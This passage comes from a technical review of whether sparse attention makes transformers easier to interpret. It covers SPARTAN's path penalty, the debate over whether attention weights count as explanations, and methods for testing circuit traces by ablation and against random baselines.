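to the total. Both factors include the path that simply stays in place. An edge from a position that has already collected information from ten tokens therefore costs eleven times as much as an edge from a position that has read nothing, if the rest of the network is the same.

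The same multiplication makes a path penalty awkward in deep models. SPARTAN had three layers in its simulated tests. In a 12-layer GPT-2 with all its gates open, the sum would start above $10^{26}$, and training would have to balance it against the loss while it fell by more than twenty orders of magnitude. Limiting the number of tokens with at least one path would be closer to the goal of tracing, but a token counts the same whether it has one path or a thousand, so closing a single edge would often leave the count unchanged and provide little training signal.

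### SPARTAN's tests against known graphs

Lei and colleagues could check their traces against the known rules of their simulations, whereas nobody has a list of the true connections between the words of a sentence. The first simulation was a version of the video game Pong with four objects: two paddles, a ball and the score. The ball always influences the paddles, which follow it. A paddle influences the ball only when they collide, and the ball influences the score only when it crosses the left or right boundary. The second, CREATE, is the simulation with balls and cannons from the previous section, in which objects influence one another when they collide or interact.

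The model predicts each object's next state, and its path matrix serves as the graph of which object influenced which. The training data also included altered versions of each simulation, for example with gravity switched off. An extra token represented each alteration, and the model had to infer which objects the alteration affected.

They scored each learned graph by its structural Hamming distance, the number of edges that must change to turn it into the true graph. They compared SPARTAN with a dense transformer, whose attention weights they thresholded, and with a model that learns one fixed graph for all situations. The lower half of the table repeats the previous section's results for removing irrelevant objects and adds results for Pong and traffic.

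| | Pong | CREATE | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distance from the reference graph** | | | |
| SPARTAN | 1.51 | 1.17 | 6.84 |
| Dense transformer with threshold | 6.37 | 6.29 | 10.6 |
| Fixed graph | 5.42 | 8.77 | – |
| **Change in error after removing objects** | | | |
| SPARTAN | 24.5% | 28.6% | 13.9% |
| Dense transformer | 1,140% | 138% | 32.8% |
| Fixed graph | 22.2% | 73.6% | – |

SPARTAN's graphs are much closer to the true graph than the dense transformer's. Lei and colleagues chose the dense model's threshold by testing which one brought its graphs closest to the true graph, an unfair advantage that isn't available when the true graph is unknown. The two models predicted about equally well, so predictive accuracy doesn't explain the difference in their graphs.

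No threshold could fully repair the dense graph. A dense model can predict correctly as long as the one weight it needs is above zero. Its training doesn't require that weight to be larger than the others, so any threshold may keep irrelevant edges or drop the necessary one. When training penalizes open gates, keeping an irrelevant edge adds to the penalty, and dropping the necessary one raises the prediction error.

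The 1.51 errors per graph in unaltered Pong are still substantial, because at many moments the only true edges between different objects are the two from the ball to the paddles. In CREATE, objects influence one another only during brief interactions, so the true graph is often nearly empty, and a model with hardly any edges might also have a small distance. A comparison with an empty graph would have shown how small. But SPARTAN's prediction error in CREATE was slightly lower than the dense transformer's, so it can't have dropped many edges that it needed.

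The removal test supports the same conclusion without relying on the number of edges. The fixed graph did slightly better than SPARTAN in Pong, where the true connections hardly change, and much worse in CREATE, where they change with every collision.

The traffic test used real recordings from Waymo, a self-driving car company. Each scene has about 50 vehicles and 800 map lines, and the model predicts where one vehicle will go over the next nine seconds. SPARTAN mostly attended to vehicles in neighbouring lanes, in line with human judgments of which vehicles matter. A simpler method, which restricts each token's attention to its nearest neighbours, reduced the change in error after removals from 32.8% to 25.5%, still well above SPARTAN's 13.9%.

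This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the simulations, because the reference graphs come from people's labels of which vehicles they thought were relevant. Lei and colleagues call these labels subjective and use them only for rough comparison. The removal test also uses these labels to define which vehicles are irrelevant, so both traffic results depend on them.

Lei and colleagues do not prove that their method finds the true graph when the number of objects varies from scene to scene. They titled the 2024 version of their paper *SPARTAN: A Sparse Transformer Learning Local Causation*. The wording of the final version, published in 2025, fits the evidence better. The title replaces "Learning Local Causation" with "Attending to What Matters", and the abstract now refers mainly to "context-dependent interaction graphs".

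### Why objects are easier to trace than words

SPARTAN's input already separates the scene into objects. In the two simulations, Lei and colleagues cut each object out of the image using its true outline, then encoded it separately. A path from the ball's token to the paddle's token therefore starts from a vector that describes only the ball. Lei and colleagues list this dependence on pre-separated objects as a limitation.

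A word token has no such clear boundary. In the example prompt, a path matrix can show that both "opposite" and "large" have a path to the prediction, but not whether the model combined them into "the opposite of large".

Objects also influence one another in a way that suits sparse graphs. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2026) studied the dynamics of reinforcement-learning tasks, in which a program learns by trial and error. They found that the full graph of influences is rarely sparse, but the graph at a given moment often is. The sparsity comes in short clusters, for example when objects touch, and affects only some variables. To use it, a method has to compute a new graph at every step instead of relying on a fixed one.

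The model also rarely needs to pass information through an intermediate object in such a simulation. If a ball hits a wall, the model can read the wall directly, so penalizing longer paths does little harm. In a language model, a longer path may be part of the algorithm. The induction head needs its first step to find the right position, and the addition model has to combine two digits into a carry before another position can read it. A strong path penalty could push a language model away from such two-step solutions even if they are the simplest way to do the task.

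### Work in 2026 that reuses the path matrix

In their game-playing networks, Horsch and colleagues set a target for the number of paths instead of minimising it:

$$\text{penalty} = \left(\alpha - \frac{\text{open paths}}{\text{maximum possible paths}}\right)^2$$

Most experiments used $\alpha = 0.05$. Dividing by the maximum keeps the penalty between 0 and 1 regardless of how many layers the network has.

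A network that keeps only 5% of its paths can keep a much larger share of its edges. With three attention layers, keeping 37% of the edges in each layer leaves about 5% of the paths, ignoring residual connections. The penalty also grows when the share of open paths falls below the 5% target, so training may keep some paths open only to reach it. An open path in such a network is therefore weaker evidence that the network needs that path than it would be in SPARTAN, where every path adds to the penalty.

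The networks trained on 200 levels of each game and then played new ones. In a dodgeball game, where the player mainly needs to watch its surroundings, the average score rose from 3.85 with dense attention to 10.95 with the path penalty. In a maze game it rose only from 4.88 to 5.41. Horsch and colleagues expected this difference, because finding a way through a maze requires information about almost all of it. The better scores on unseen levels suggest that the sparse networks relied less on irrelevant details, but there was no true graph to compare the paths with.

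*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (Baumgartner, Lei and colleagues, 2026) used SPARTAN to recover hidden physical quantities, such as friction or spring stiffness, from recordings of moving objects. One network turns a recording into a few numbers, and SPARTAN predicts the motion from those numbers and the starting state. The path penalty limits how many parts of the system each number influences.

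Their argument for why this works is simple when there are two hidden quantities and each affects one variable. The true graph then has two edges. If the model learned half the sum and half the difference of the two quantities, it could predict equally well, but each variable would depend on both of these values, so the graph would need four edges. Minimizing the number of edges favors the separate quantities. Baumgartner and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a quantity can be recovered if no other quantity influences everything that it influences. This condition is easier to meet if the graph changes over time, because two quantities only need to differ in their influence at some moments.

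The proof holds only if the true system is sparse enough, the learned graph has no more edges than the true one, and the number of hidden quantities is known in advance. Nobody can check any of these conditions for a language model, because the true graph behind ordinary text is unknown.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested the method on four simulated systems, with eight training runs for each. SPARTAN recovered the hidden quantities well in all four. A model with a fixed graph succeeded in the two systems where the theory predicted a fixed graph would be enough, and did worse in the two where the connections change. In the simulation of five colliding balls, a dense transformer with no sparsity penalty also separated the quantities well. They suspect that softmax attention itself favors sparse connections in simple situations like this one.

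## Whether the size of a surviving weight shows what the model used

A path matrix can show which tokens had a route to an answer, but it doesn't rank the edges along those routes. The obvious way to rank them is by attention weight. Researchers argued in 2019 over whether this works for dense attention, and in 2021 another group tested whether it works better when attention is sparse.

### The dispute over dense attention

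In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) trained small text classifiers and question-answering models, most of them with a BiLSTM encoder. A BiLSTM is a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so its vector for each word also holds information about the surrounding words. A single attention step averages these vectors, and the model uses the average to produce its answer.

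If the weights explain the answer, they should agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace compared them with the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a word's input changes slightly, and leave-one-out, which is how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of words in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, the weights had an average τ of about 0.44 with the gradient and 0.34 with leave-one-out. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, the figures for the gradient were only 0.07 and 0.21. Gradient and leave-one-out agreed better with each other than either did with the weights.

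Jain and Wallace also replaced the attention weights in trained models. For one negative review, the model put much of its weight on "waste". They found a different set of weights that favored words such as "was" and left the prediction the same.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Then they did the same with a randomly chosen weight. In a model that attends to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84% to 90% of the texts, depending on the dataset. They suggest this is because several sentences often carry the same evidence. Removing the largest weight did usually change the output probabilities more than removing a random one, so the weights were informative to some degree. But when they kept removing weights until the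 decision changed, removing them in order of gradient took fewer removals than removing them in order of size for more than half of the texts in 10 of 16 models.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights prove little because no trained attention layer produced them. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text while keeping the rest of the model frozen. A binary classifier also reduces a review to one number, so it's no surprise that many different averages lead to the same result.

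Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether a model's original weights carry information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure between 0 and 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and only 0.700 with weights from a second model trained to attend elsewhere. On medical records about anemia, however, the second model's weights worked as well as the originals.

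They also trained the full model with all attention weights fixed to be equal. Replacing learned attention with equal weights lowered the F1 score from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb, from 0.831 to 0.822 on SST (a set of short film-review sentences), and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the newsgroup posts. If a model does almost as well with equal weights, its learned weights are weak evidence of what the task required.

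### Meister and colleagues' test of sparse attention

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, used these three datasets. They trained some classifiers with a BiLSTM encoder and others with a transformer encoder that had two layers with one head each. A final attention step averages either encoder's output vectors. For this step, they used softmax, sparsemax or sparsegen, the version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity. They do not describe making the attention layers within the transformer encoder sparse.

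They then measured the importance of the input tokens and, separately, of the internal vectors that the final step averages. The table gives each measure's average correlation with the attention weights, first for softmax and then for sparsemax.

| | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal vectors, gradient** | | | |
| BiLSTM | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
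| **Internal vectors, leave-one-out** | | | |
| BiLSTM | 0.79 → 0.98 | 0.70 → 0.99 | 0.49 → 0.98 |
| Transformer | 0.10 → 0.19 | 0.05 → 0.15 | 0.16 → 0.25 |
| **Input tokens, gradient** | | | |
| BiLSTM | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Transformer | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| **Input tokens, leave-one-out** | | | |
| BiLSTM | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.35 → 0.34 |
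| Transformer | 0.20 → 0.21 | 0.05 → 0.14 | 0.33 → 0.30 |

On IMDb, sparsemax weights agree much better than softmax weights with the gradient importance of the internal vectors, but less well with the gradient importance of the input tokens. Meister and colleagues conclude that sparse attention may identify influential internal vectors but doesn't identify a small set of influential words. They suspect that sparsity makes attention less suitable as an explanation.

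The other results for input tokens are mixed, with the value falling in seven of the twelve comparisons and rising in five. The correlation with gradients falls on all three datasets for the transformer, but only on IMDb for the BiLSTM. The largest rise, from 0.25 to 0.45 on SST, is nearly as big as the largest fall, from 0.67 to 0.44 on IMDb. The values also vary a lot, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.28.

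(These figures come from the appendix of the longer version, which the conference proceedings leave out. The appendix lists the datasets in a different order in another table, so it's easy to misread a column. The labels here seem to be right, because the leave-one-out figures for the softmax BiLSTM are close to Jain and Wallace's on each dataset.)

### How exact zeros affect the correlations

Much of the high correlation with the internal vectors follows from how the classifier works. An internal vector can affect the output only through the final attention step, so small changes to a vector that sparsemax excludes have no effect. Its weight and gradient are both exactly zero, so it ranks below every surviving vector on both measures.

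The version of Kendall's τ that Meister and colleagues used adjusts for ties:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{U_w\,U_g}}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $U_w$ counts the pairs with different weights, and $U_g$ counts the pairs with different importance.

Suppose a review has 179 words, the average for this version of IMDb, and sparsemax keeps 10 of them. Weights and gradients automatically agree on the order of all $10 \times 169 = 1{,}690$ pairs of one surviving and one excluded vector. They can disagree only on the 45 pairs of surviving vectors. If they ranked the survivors in unrelated orders, $\tau_b$ would still be about $1{,}690/1{,}735 = 0.97$. Even if one order were the reverse of the other, it would be 0.95. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore almost no evidence about whether a larger surviving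 weight means more influence.

The same zeros lower the correlation with the input tokens. An excluded word can still influence the output through its neighbours' vectors, so its gradient is rarely exactly zero. The 169 excluded words all have the same weight but different importance. With 15,931 pairs of words in total, the highest possible correlation is

$$\tau_b = \frac{1{,}735}{\sqrt{1{,}735 \times 15{,}931}} = 0.33,$$

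even if every surviving word matters more than every excluded one and the weights rank the survivors perfectly. Softmax weights rarely tie, so their correlation can reach 1.

This makes the fall from 0.36 to 0.31 hard to interpret. Another team's similar classifier kept about 13 words per IMDb review under sparsemax. If Meister and colleagues' BiLSTM kept as many, the highest correlation it could reach would be about 0.37, and 0.31 would be close to perfect agreement. Meister and colleagues also found that the correlation on IMDb falls steadily as they make sparsegen sparser. The highest possible correlation falls too, so some decline would occur even with a perfect ranking. It would be fairer to compare the rankings among the surviving words only, and to report separately how important the excluded words are.

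The leave-one-out results for the transformer don't fit this account. Deleting an internal vector with zero weight should leave the output unchanged, so this correlation should also be close to 1 under sparsemax, as it is for the BiLSTM. Instead it is between 0.15 and 0.25. The deleted vector may have reached the output by another route, but the paper doesn't explain the result.

### Many words in one vector

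Meister and colleagues' main objection, which doesn't depend on the correlations, is that an internal vector doesn't stand for a single word. They measured how evenly the influence on each vector is spread over the input words, using a normalised entropy that is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if every word has the same amount. On IMDb with sparsemax, it averaged 0.72 for both encoders. In a 179-word review, that is the same entropy as about 42 words with equal influence. The lowest value on SST was 0.63, equivalent to about six words in a typical sentence of 19.

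A large weight on one of these vectors may therefore reflect any of a few dozen words. Jain and Wallace's results also point to mixing as a problem. When they used an encoder that processes each word separately, so that no vector contains information from neighbouring words, the correlation between weights and gradients rose from 0.44 to about 0.67 on IMDb, and from 0.07–0.21 to 0.75–0.79 on the newsgroup posts.

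A model can also move information to other positions if training requires it. Meister and colleagues trained a BiLSTM on IMDb to attend as differently as possible from the original model. Accuracy stayed at 90% when they retrained the whole network, but fell to 76% when they changed only the attention weights. They attribute the difference to the retrained encoder storing the information it needed in other vectors.

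The paper also suggests that sparse attention itself may encourage mixing, but its measurements don't support this. Entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax in five of six comparisons, and in the sixth, the two differed by only 0.01.

Another result from Meister and colleagues appears to contradict their interpretation of it. They measured how evenly importance for the final output is spread over the input words, and correlated this entropy with sparsegen's parameter $\lambda$. The correlations are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since the paper states that a larger $\lambda$ makes attention sparser, sparser attention goes with lower entropy, meaning that importance is concentrated on fewer words. Yet the paper takes the negative correlations to mean that entropy increases with sparsity. Either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong, and the proceedings version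 repeats both.

If the numbers are right, this result favors sparse attention. But the entropy was still high in every setting, so sparsity didn't narrow the influential words to a short list.

### Why a weight is not a contribution

Even if every position held information about only one token, a position with a large weight could still contribute little to the head's output, because value vectors differ in length. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) corrects for this by measuring $\lVert a_{ij} W_O v_j \rVert$, the length of the vector the head writes from position $j$ to position $i$.

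A vector's length still leaves out its direction. Suppose a sparse head reads two sources and writes a vector of two numbers, and only the first number affects the score for the answer.

| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Vector before weighting | (0.5, 0) | (−2, 1.5) |
| Vector after weighting | (0.4, 0) | (−0.4, 0.3) |
| Length after weighting | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Effect on the answer's score | +0.4 | −0.4 |

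A has four times the weight of B, but B's weighted vector is longer. Their effects on the answer are equal and opposite, so the head doesn't change the score. If a later layer uses only the second number, everything it gets from this head comes from B.

Removing A lowers the score by 0.4 if B keeps its weight. If the head rescales the remaining weight to one, as in Serrano and Smith's experiments, removing A lowers the score by 2, while removing B raises it by only 0.5. An analyst who ranks A and B by effect therefore also has to say how they removed each one.

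Cancellation can also happen between heads. An analyst can compare the direct effects of edges by projecting each weighted vector onto the direction that raises the chosen logit, which keeps the sign of each effect.

Comparing weights is even less reliable when the edges belong to different heads. Each head has its own value and output matrices, so a weight of 0.3 in one head may move a much larger vector than a weight of 0.9 in another. Under sparsemax or entmax, a head that keeps only one source gives it a weight of exactly 1, however useful that source is.

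### The case for sparse attention as an explanation

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, judged explanations by whether they let someone else predict the model's answer. A classifier labels a text, an explanation method selects some of its words, and a listener who sees only those words guesses the classifier's label. The share of correct guesses is the communication success rate.

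In most experiments the listener was a simple model that ignores word order. On IMDb, ten randomly chosen words gave a success rate of 67.3%. The ten words with the largest gradient-based scores gave 86.3%, and the ten with the largest softmax weights gave 93.1%. On Yelp reviews, the figures were 70.5% for gradients and 81.0% for softmax weights. With sparsemax, the listener could receive every word with a non-zero weight, so nobody had to choose the number of words in advance. On IMDb this gave 93.2% with an average of 13 words.

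The results were similar when people guessed the classifier's IMDb label. They were right 89.3% of the time when shown five words chosen by softmax weight, compared with 73.5% for five words chosen by gradient. With the words that sparsemax kept, they were right 87.8% of the time. The softmax and sparsemax figures come from different classifiers, so the small difference between them doesn't show which of the two gives better explanations.

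Meister and colleagues acknowledge that these results favor sparse attention. But a high success rate shows only that the selected words are informative about the answer, and the classifier may have used other words. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "boring", a person can guess the label from either word, whichever one the model relied on.

Treviso and Martins also trained a separate explainer together with its listener. People who saw the explainer's words, fewer than three per review on average, predicted the IMDb label 96.8% of the time, better than with any of the attention methods. But the explainer was not part of the classifier, so its words had no role in producing the label. On SNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences relate, the trained listener was right 93.5% of the time with the explainer's words, but people were right only 58% of the time.

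Treviso and Martins' classifier applies attention to the output of a recurrent network, so a word with zero weight can still affect the answer through a neighbour's vector. They argue that sparse attention is more faithful by construction, because the same weights that select the words also produce the answer, but this would require the attention step to read the words themselves.

### How far gradients can settle the question

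The gradient is also an imperfect measure of importance. If a review contains five strongly negative words, the prediction may already be so close to certain that a small change to any one of them hardly affects it. All five would then have small gradients, even though the model relied on them together.

Jain and Wallace stopped the gradient at the attention module, so it also leaves out how each word changes the attention weights. A low correlation between weights and gradients could therefore mean that the weights are wrong, that the gradients are wrong, or that the two measure different things. Wiegreffe and Pinter nevertheless found this part of Jain and Wallace's paper convincing.

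Later work tested measures of importance on larger models, using tasks with a known answer. In *The Fragile Truth of Saliency* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues hid a made-up password in a long text and asked Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta, to repeat it. They measured what share of the total importance each method assigned to the password sentence, the question and the system prompt. The rest of the text was filler.

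The tested methods included gradients and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers. Even on the shortest prompts, more than half of the importance went to the filler, often to punctuation and common words such as "the". Beyond 2,000 tokens, several methods did little better than giving every token the same importance.

Exact zeros could help with this problem, because thousands of irrelevant tokens would no longer each receive a small share of the attention. But Zhang and colleagues tested only a dense model, and rollout combines all its layers, so the result doesn't show how well the weights in a single sparse layer would show which tokens the model used.

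They also changed the attention scores directly, using a text with three conflicting passwords. The model initially gave the first password the highest probability. When they gradually raised the scores of the sentence containing the second password, that password's probability rose from about 14% to about 40%, and the model's answer changed. Attention therefore affected the answer, even though the unmodified weights had been a poor guide to importance.

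A method based on this learns how much extra attention to give each token to make the answer more likely. It assigned 10 to 30% more of the importance to the right tokens than earlier methods. However, the method measures how much extra attention to a token would help, which may differ from how much the model used that token in the original run.

### From small classifiers to language models

Meister and colleagues' models differ from a sparsified language model in ways that affect the result. Their BiLSTM mixes information from different words before attention begins, so making attention sparse can't prevent that mixing. Draye and colleagues put gates on every head in every layer, which limits the mixing and lets an analyst follow the remaining edges back to the tokens.

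In the first layer, each source vector comes from a single token, so it is clear which token a weight there refers to. This may be one reason Draye and colleagues' four-layer addition model is so easy to interpret, since it reads the digits in its first layer. The objection applies again in later layers.

The tasks also differ. A sentiment classifier can often reach the right answer from any of several words, and equal weights worked almost as well as learned ones. To find a name or password far back in a text, a model must select the right position. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed evidence of this difference in Jain and Wallace's results. Random changes to the weights had much more effect in a question-answering task based on CNN news articles, where the model had to pick one name from a long text.

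The edge penalty is another reason to trust surviving edges more than sparsemax weights, but it supports only the claim that an open edge tends to be useful. The penalty does not depend on the size of the weight, so training does not specifically push larger weights to have larger effects. Because so few rows in the sparsified GPT-2 have an open edge, comparing edges usually means comparing different heads.

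Barez and colleagues list interpretable attention patterns as the main benefit of training with sparse attention. That reasonably describes what a person can read from an attention map, but a token with a large weight may still contribute little.

Experiments that remove whole heads from dense transformers also suggest caution in treating large weights as a sign of importance. Kadem and Zheng review two such studies from 2019. In one study, the heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the most important, and some could be removed with little effect. In the other, heads that put large weights on neighbouring tokens were among the least important, while heads with lower weights that handled rare words were essential.

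To check this in a sparse language model, an analyst can rank only the open edges on a prompt, separately by weight, by the length of the weighted vector, and by how much the chosen logit changes when each edge is removed. Leaving out the closed edges avoids the automatic agreement that inflated the correlations for sparsemax. If the ranking by weight predicts the logit changes no better than a random order, line thickness on an attention map should show those changes instead of the weights.

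## Checking a trace by intervention

Suppose a trace of `The opposite of "large" is "` lists five edges from "large" at position 5 to the last position. If the list is right, cutting those edges should damage the answer, and cutting the others should do little. An analyst can test this in five steps:

1. Choose an output measure and a contrasting prompt. Here, $y$ could again be the logit of "small" minus the logit of "cold", with "hot" replacing "large" in the contrasting prompt.
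2. Cut the listed edges, or replace what they move with what they move on the contrasting prompt, and record how far $y$ falls.
3. Keep only the listed edges and record how much of $y$ remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random sets of the same number of edges.
5. Repeat the whole test on prompts that played no part in choosing the edges.

It helps to express each result as the share of the answer that survives:

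$$\text{share} = \frac{y_{\text{changed}} - y_{\text{contrast}}}{y_{\text{original}} - y_{\text{contrast}}}$$

Suppose $y$ is 4 on the "large" prompt and −3 on the "hot" prompt. If $y$ is 3.3 when only the five edges remain, those edges preserve 6.3/7, or 90%, of the difference between the two prompts.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) calls a circuit sufficient if it still performs the task without the rest of the model, and necessary if the model fails without it. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other, so an analyst needs both:

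| After cutting the edges | With only those edges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer fails | Answer survives | The edges carry the answer on this prompt |
| Answer fails | Answer fails | The model needs these edges and others |
| Answer survives | Answer survives | Another route can replace them |
| Answer survives | Answer fails | The trace missed the main route |

The output measure should be specific to the task and keep its sign. *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (Faumi, 2026) shows why, using indirect object identification (IOI), in which GPT-2 has to complete `Then, Mary and John went to the park. Mary gave a ball to` with "John". After Faumi removed 30% of the MLP neurons by a magnitude criterion, all 26 attention heads of the known IOI circuit were still there. But the heads that normally raise the right name's logit now lowered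 it, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Its perplexity was still better than that of a model with randomly removed heads (74.6 versus 140.1, where lower is better).

A logit difference can also hide an effect. If the five edges raised the logits of "small" and "cold" equally, cutting them would leave $y$ unchanged, so it helps to try several rivals. "Large" is a useful rival in the example because a model that copies the quoted word without inverting it would raise that logit.

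The analyst also has to decide whether to recompute the gates and weights in later layers after cutting an early edge. The cut changes the inputs to later heads, so their gates may open or close. Holding all later gates and weights fixed tests only the listed route. Recomputing them lets other heads compensate, as they seemed to do in the Aunt Sally experiment. Any edge that opens only after the cut may be part of a backup route.

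### Cutting an edge with and without renormalisation

Let $o = \sum_m w_m v_m$ be a head's weighted sum, with weights that add up to one. The two ways of cutting an edge described earlier, zeroing its contribution and renormalising the weights that remain, change this sum by different amounts:

$$\text{zeroing: } -w_j v_j \qquad\qquad \text{renormalising: } \frac{w_j}{1-w_j}\,(o - v_j)$$

Setting a position's attention weight to zero measures what the head moved from that position. If the remaining weights are then renormalised to sum to one, the intervention instead measures how far that position's value differs from the head's weighted average. It therefore has no effect when all source positions hold the same value, even if one of them had a weight of 0.9.

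Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its weight on "large" and 0.4 on other positions. The value vector at "large" has a component of 2.0 along the direction that raises $y$, and the others average 1.5. The head then adds $0.6 \times 2.0 + 0.4 \times 1.5 = 1.8$ to $y$. Zeroing the edge to "large" lowers this to 0.6, a drop of 1.2, but if the remaining weights are renormalised to sum to 1, it falls only to 1.5, a drop of 0.3.

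A sensible default is to cut an edge the way the model would drop it. In the gated GPT-2, that means setting the edge's weight to zero and leaving the other weights unchanged, as closing a gate does. The head often has no open edge on ordinary text, so an output of zero is normal for it. Under sparsemax, entmax or top-k, the analyst should remove the position's score and recompute the weights, then check whether another position has entered the support. The formula above doesn't cover a head with a single source, because $1 - w_j$ is zero.

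Cutting attention to a passage also differs from removing the passage. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) compared the two on maths problems that four dense models solved in written steps. Their main method deletes one step at a time and measures how much less likely the later steps become. Another version, which needs less computation, cuts attention to the step in one layer, renormalises, and sends the result directly to the output, skipping the remaining layers. They then deleted the steps that each method ranked highest and measured the damage. The rankings from cutting attention scored 35% to 47% as high as those from the main method.

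That gap has several possible causes. The version that needs less compute leaves out most of the network and doesn't account for how removing a step changes the keys and values of later steps. The scoring also favors the main method, since both delete text. But the comparison shows that a cut in one layer can be a poor substitute for changing the input.

### Comparing with random edges

Keeping a few edges may preserve some of the answer whichever edges they are. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, address the same problem for explanations that mark important words. They take the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, remove or replace the rest, and measure how much of the model's confidence remains. Then they do the same with 50 random sets of equal size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, and the p-value is

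$$p = \frac{1 + \text{random sets that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{all random sets}}$$

In one example, a model classifies "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" as positive, and an explanation selects "gorgeous" and "seductive". If this selection beats 46 of 50 random sets, its win rate is 92%, but the p-value is 5/51, or about 0.10, so a single text with 50 random sets is fairly weak evidence.

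The tests covered seven language models on four English datasets, using attention weights and gradients as explanations. Deleting the other words gave a win rate below 50% in 18 of the 56 combinations, meaning the explanation usually did worse than a random choice. Some of these rates were only just below 50% and could be due to chance, but gradients for GPT-2 on e-SNLI, a sentence-comparison task, won only 29.5% of the time.

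The results also depended on how words were removed. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, the attention explanation had a win rate of 86.4% with the other words deleted and 42.6% with them replaced by text from other examples. For a Qwen model on the same task, both methods gave about 77%. An analyst who tests edges should try at least two replacement values, such as zero and an average, and trust the results more if they agree.

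In a sparse model, the random edges used for comparison should be drawn from the open edges, preferably in the same layers as the listed ones. If only 0.22% of edges are open, five edges drawn from all visible pairs will all be closed about 99% of the time. Cutting closed edges does nothing, so cutting the edges in almost any trace would have a larger effect. On a short prompt, there may be few enough sets of open edges to test them all. With 11 open edges, for example, there are 462 ways to choose five.

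Another useful comparison is with the five open edges that have the largest attention weights. If those edges preserve the answer just as well, the analyst could have read the trace off the attention map.

### Smaller circuits in the sparsified models

Draye and colleagues measured how many attention heads and edges their dense and sparsified models need for these tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | Model |
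|---|---|---|
| Copying | Repeat the last letter of an 18-letter string | GPT-2, OLMo (longer string) |
| IOI | Name the person who receives something | GPT-2, OLMo (longer text) |
| Greater-than | Continue `The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13` with 64 or more | GPT-2 |
| Docstring | Supply the next argument name in the description of a Python function | OLMo |

For each prompt, they made a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as changing 1363 to 1301 in the greater-than example. They patched one head or edge at a time from the corrupted run into the original and ranked the components by the effect on the logit difference. Then they kept the $k$ highest-ranked components, froze the others at zero or at an average value, and looked for the smallest $k$ that preserved 90% of the logit difference.

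On the copying prompt, the sparsified GPT-2 needed 9 of its 144 heads, while the dense one needed 61. In the sparse model's heads, each position attends to a single earlier position at a fixed distance, as one expects from induction heads. Across the tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges, averaged over 20 prompts. The copying prompt, with 6.8 times fewer heads, is therefore a favorable example.

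Circuits with fewer edges are easier to read, but some of the reduction is automatic because the sparse models have so few edges to begin with. On average, GPT-2 kept one edge in 450 and OLMo kept one in 230. Since the circuits shrank by at most 97 times, they probably make up a larger share of the open edges in the sparse models than in the dense ones. That would fit with training having closed mainly edges that these tasks don't need.

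The ranking may also exaggerate the difference between the models. Heads that can compensate for one another all rank low when patched one at a time. Reaching 90% in a dense model with many such heads would then take a long list, even if a much shorter one would work. The result shows that simple ranking finds small circuits in the sparse models, but it doesn't establish the smallest possible circuit in either kind of model.

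Circuit size also depends on what replaces the removed components. Draye and colleagues tried both zero and an average for each model, dense or sparse, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. A comparison between a dense and a sparse model may therefore use different replacements. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead replaces each component with the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions on average. For the same model, this gives smaller circuits with a lower loss than earlier replacements.

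The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways such experiments differ and argues that the replacement value determines which task they test. An average over other IOI prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the experiment tests only which name the model chooses. Zeroing removes that information too. A reader objected that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless one also says which texts were averaged, and the author agreed.

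Twenty prompts are enough to show a 97-fold difference in edges, but they provide little evidence about prompts with unusual wording. In the main results, Draye and colleagues also ranked components on the same prompt they used for the test. They repeated the experiment with one ranking per task, averaged over many prompts, and again found smaller circuits in the sparse models. This makes it less likely that the reductions come from fitting the rankings to single prompts.

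A larger problem is that the comparison measures the circuit's size more than its correctness. Reaching 90% of the logit difference shows that the kept components are sufficient by that measure. It doesn't show that the model would fail without them, that a random set of open edges would do worse, or that the circuit matches the model's answers on new kinds of prompts.

### Attribution graphs

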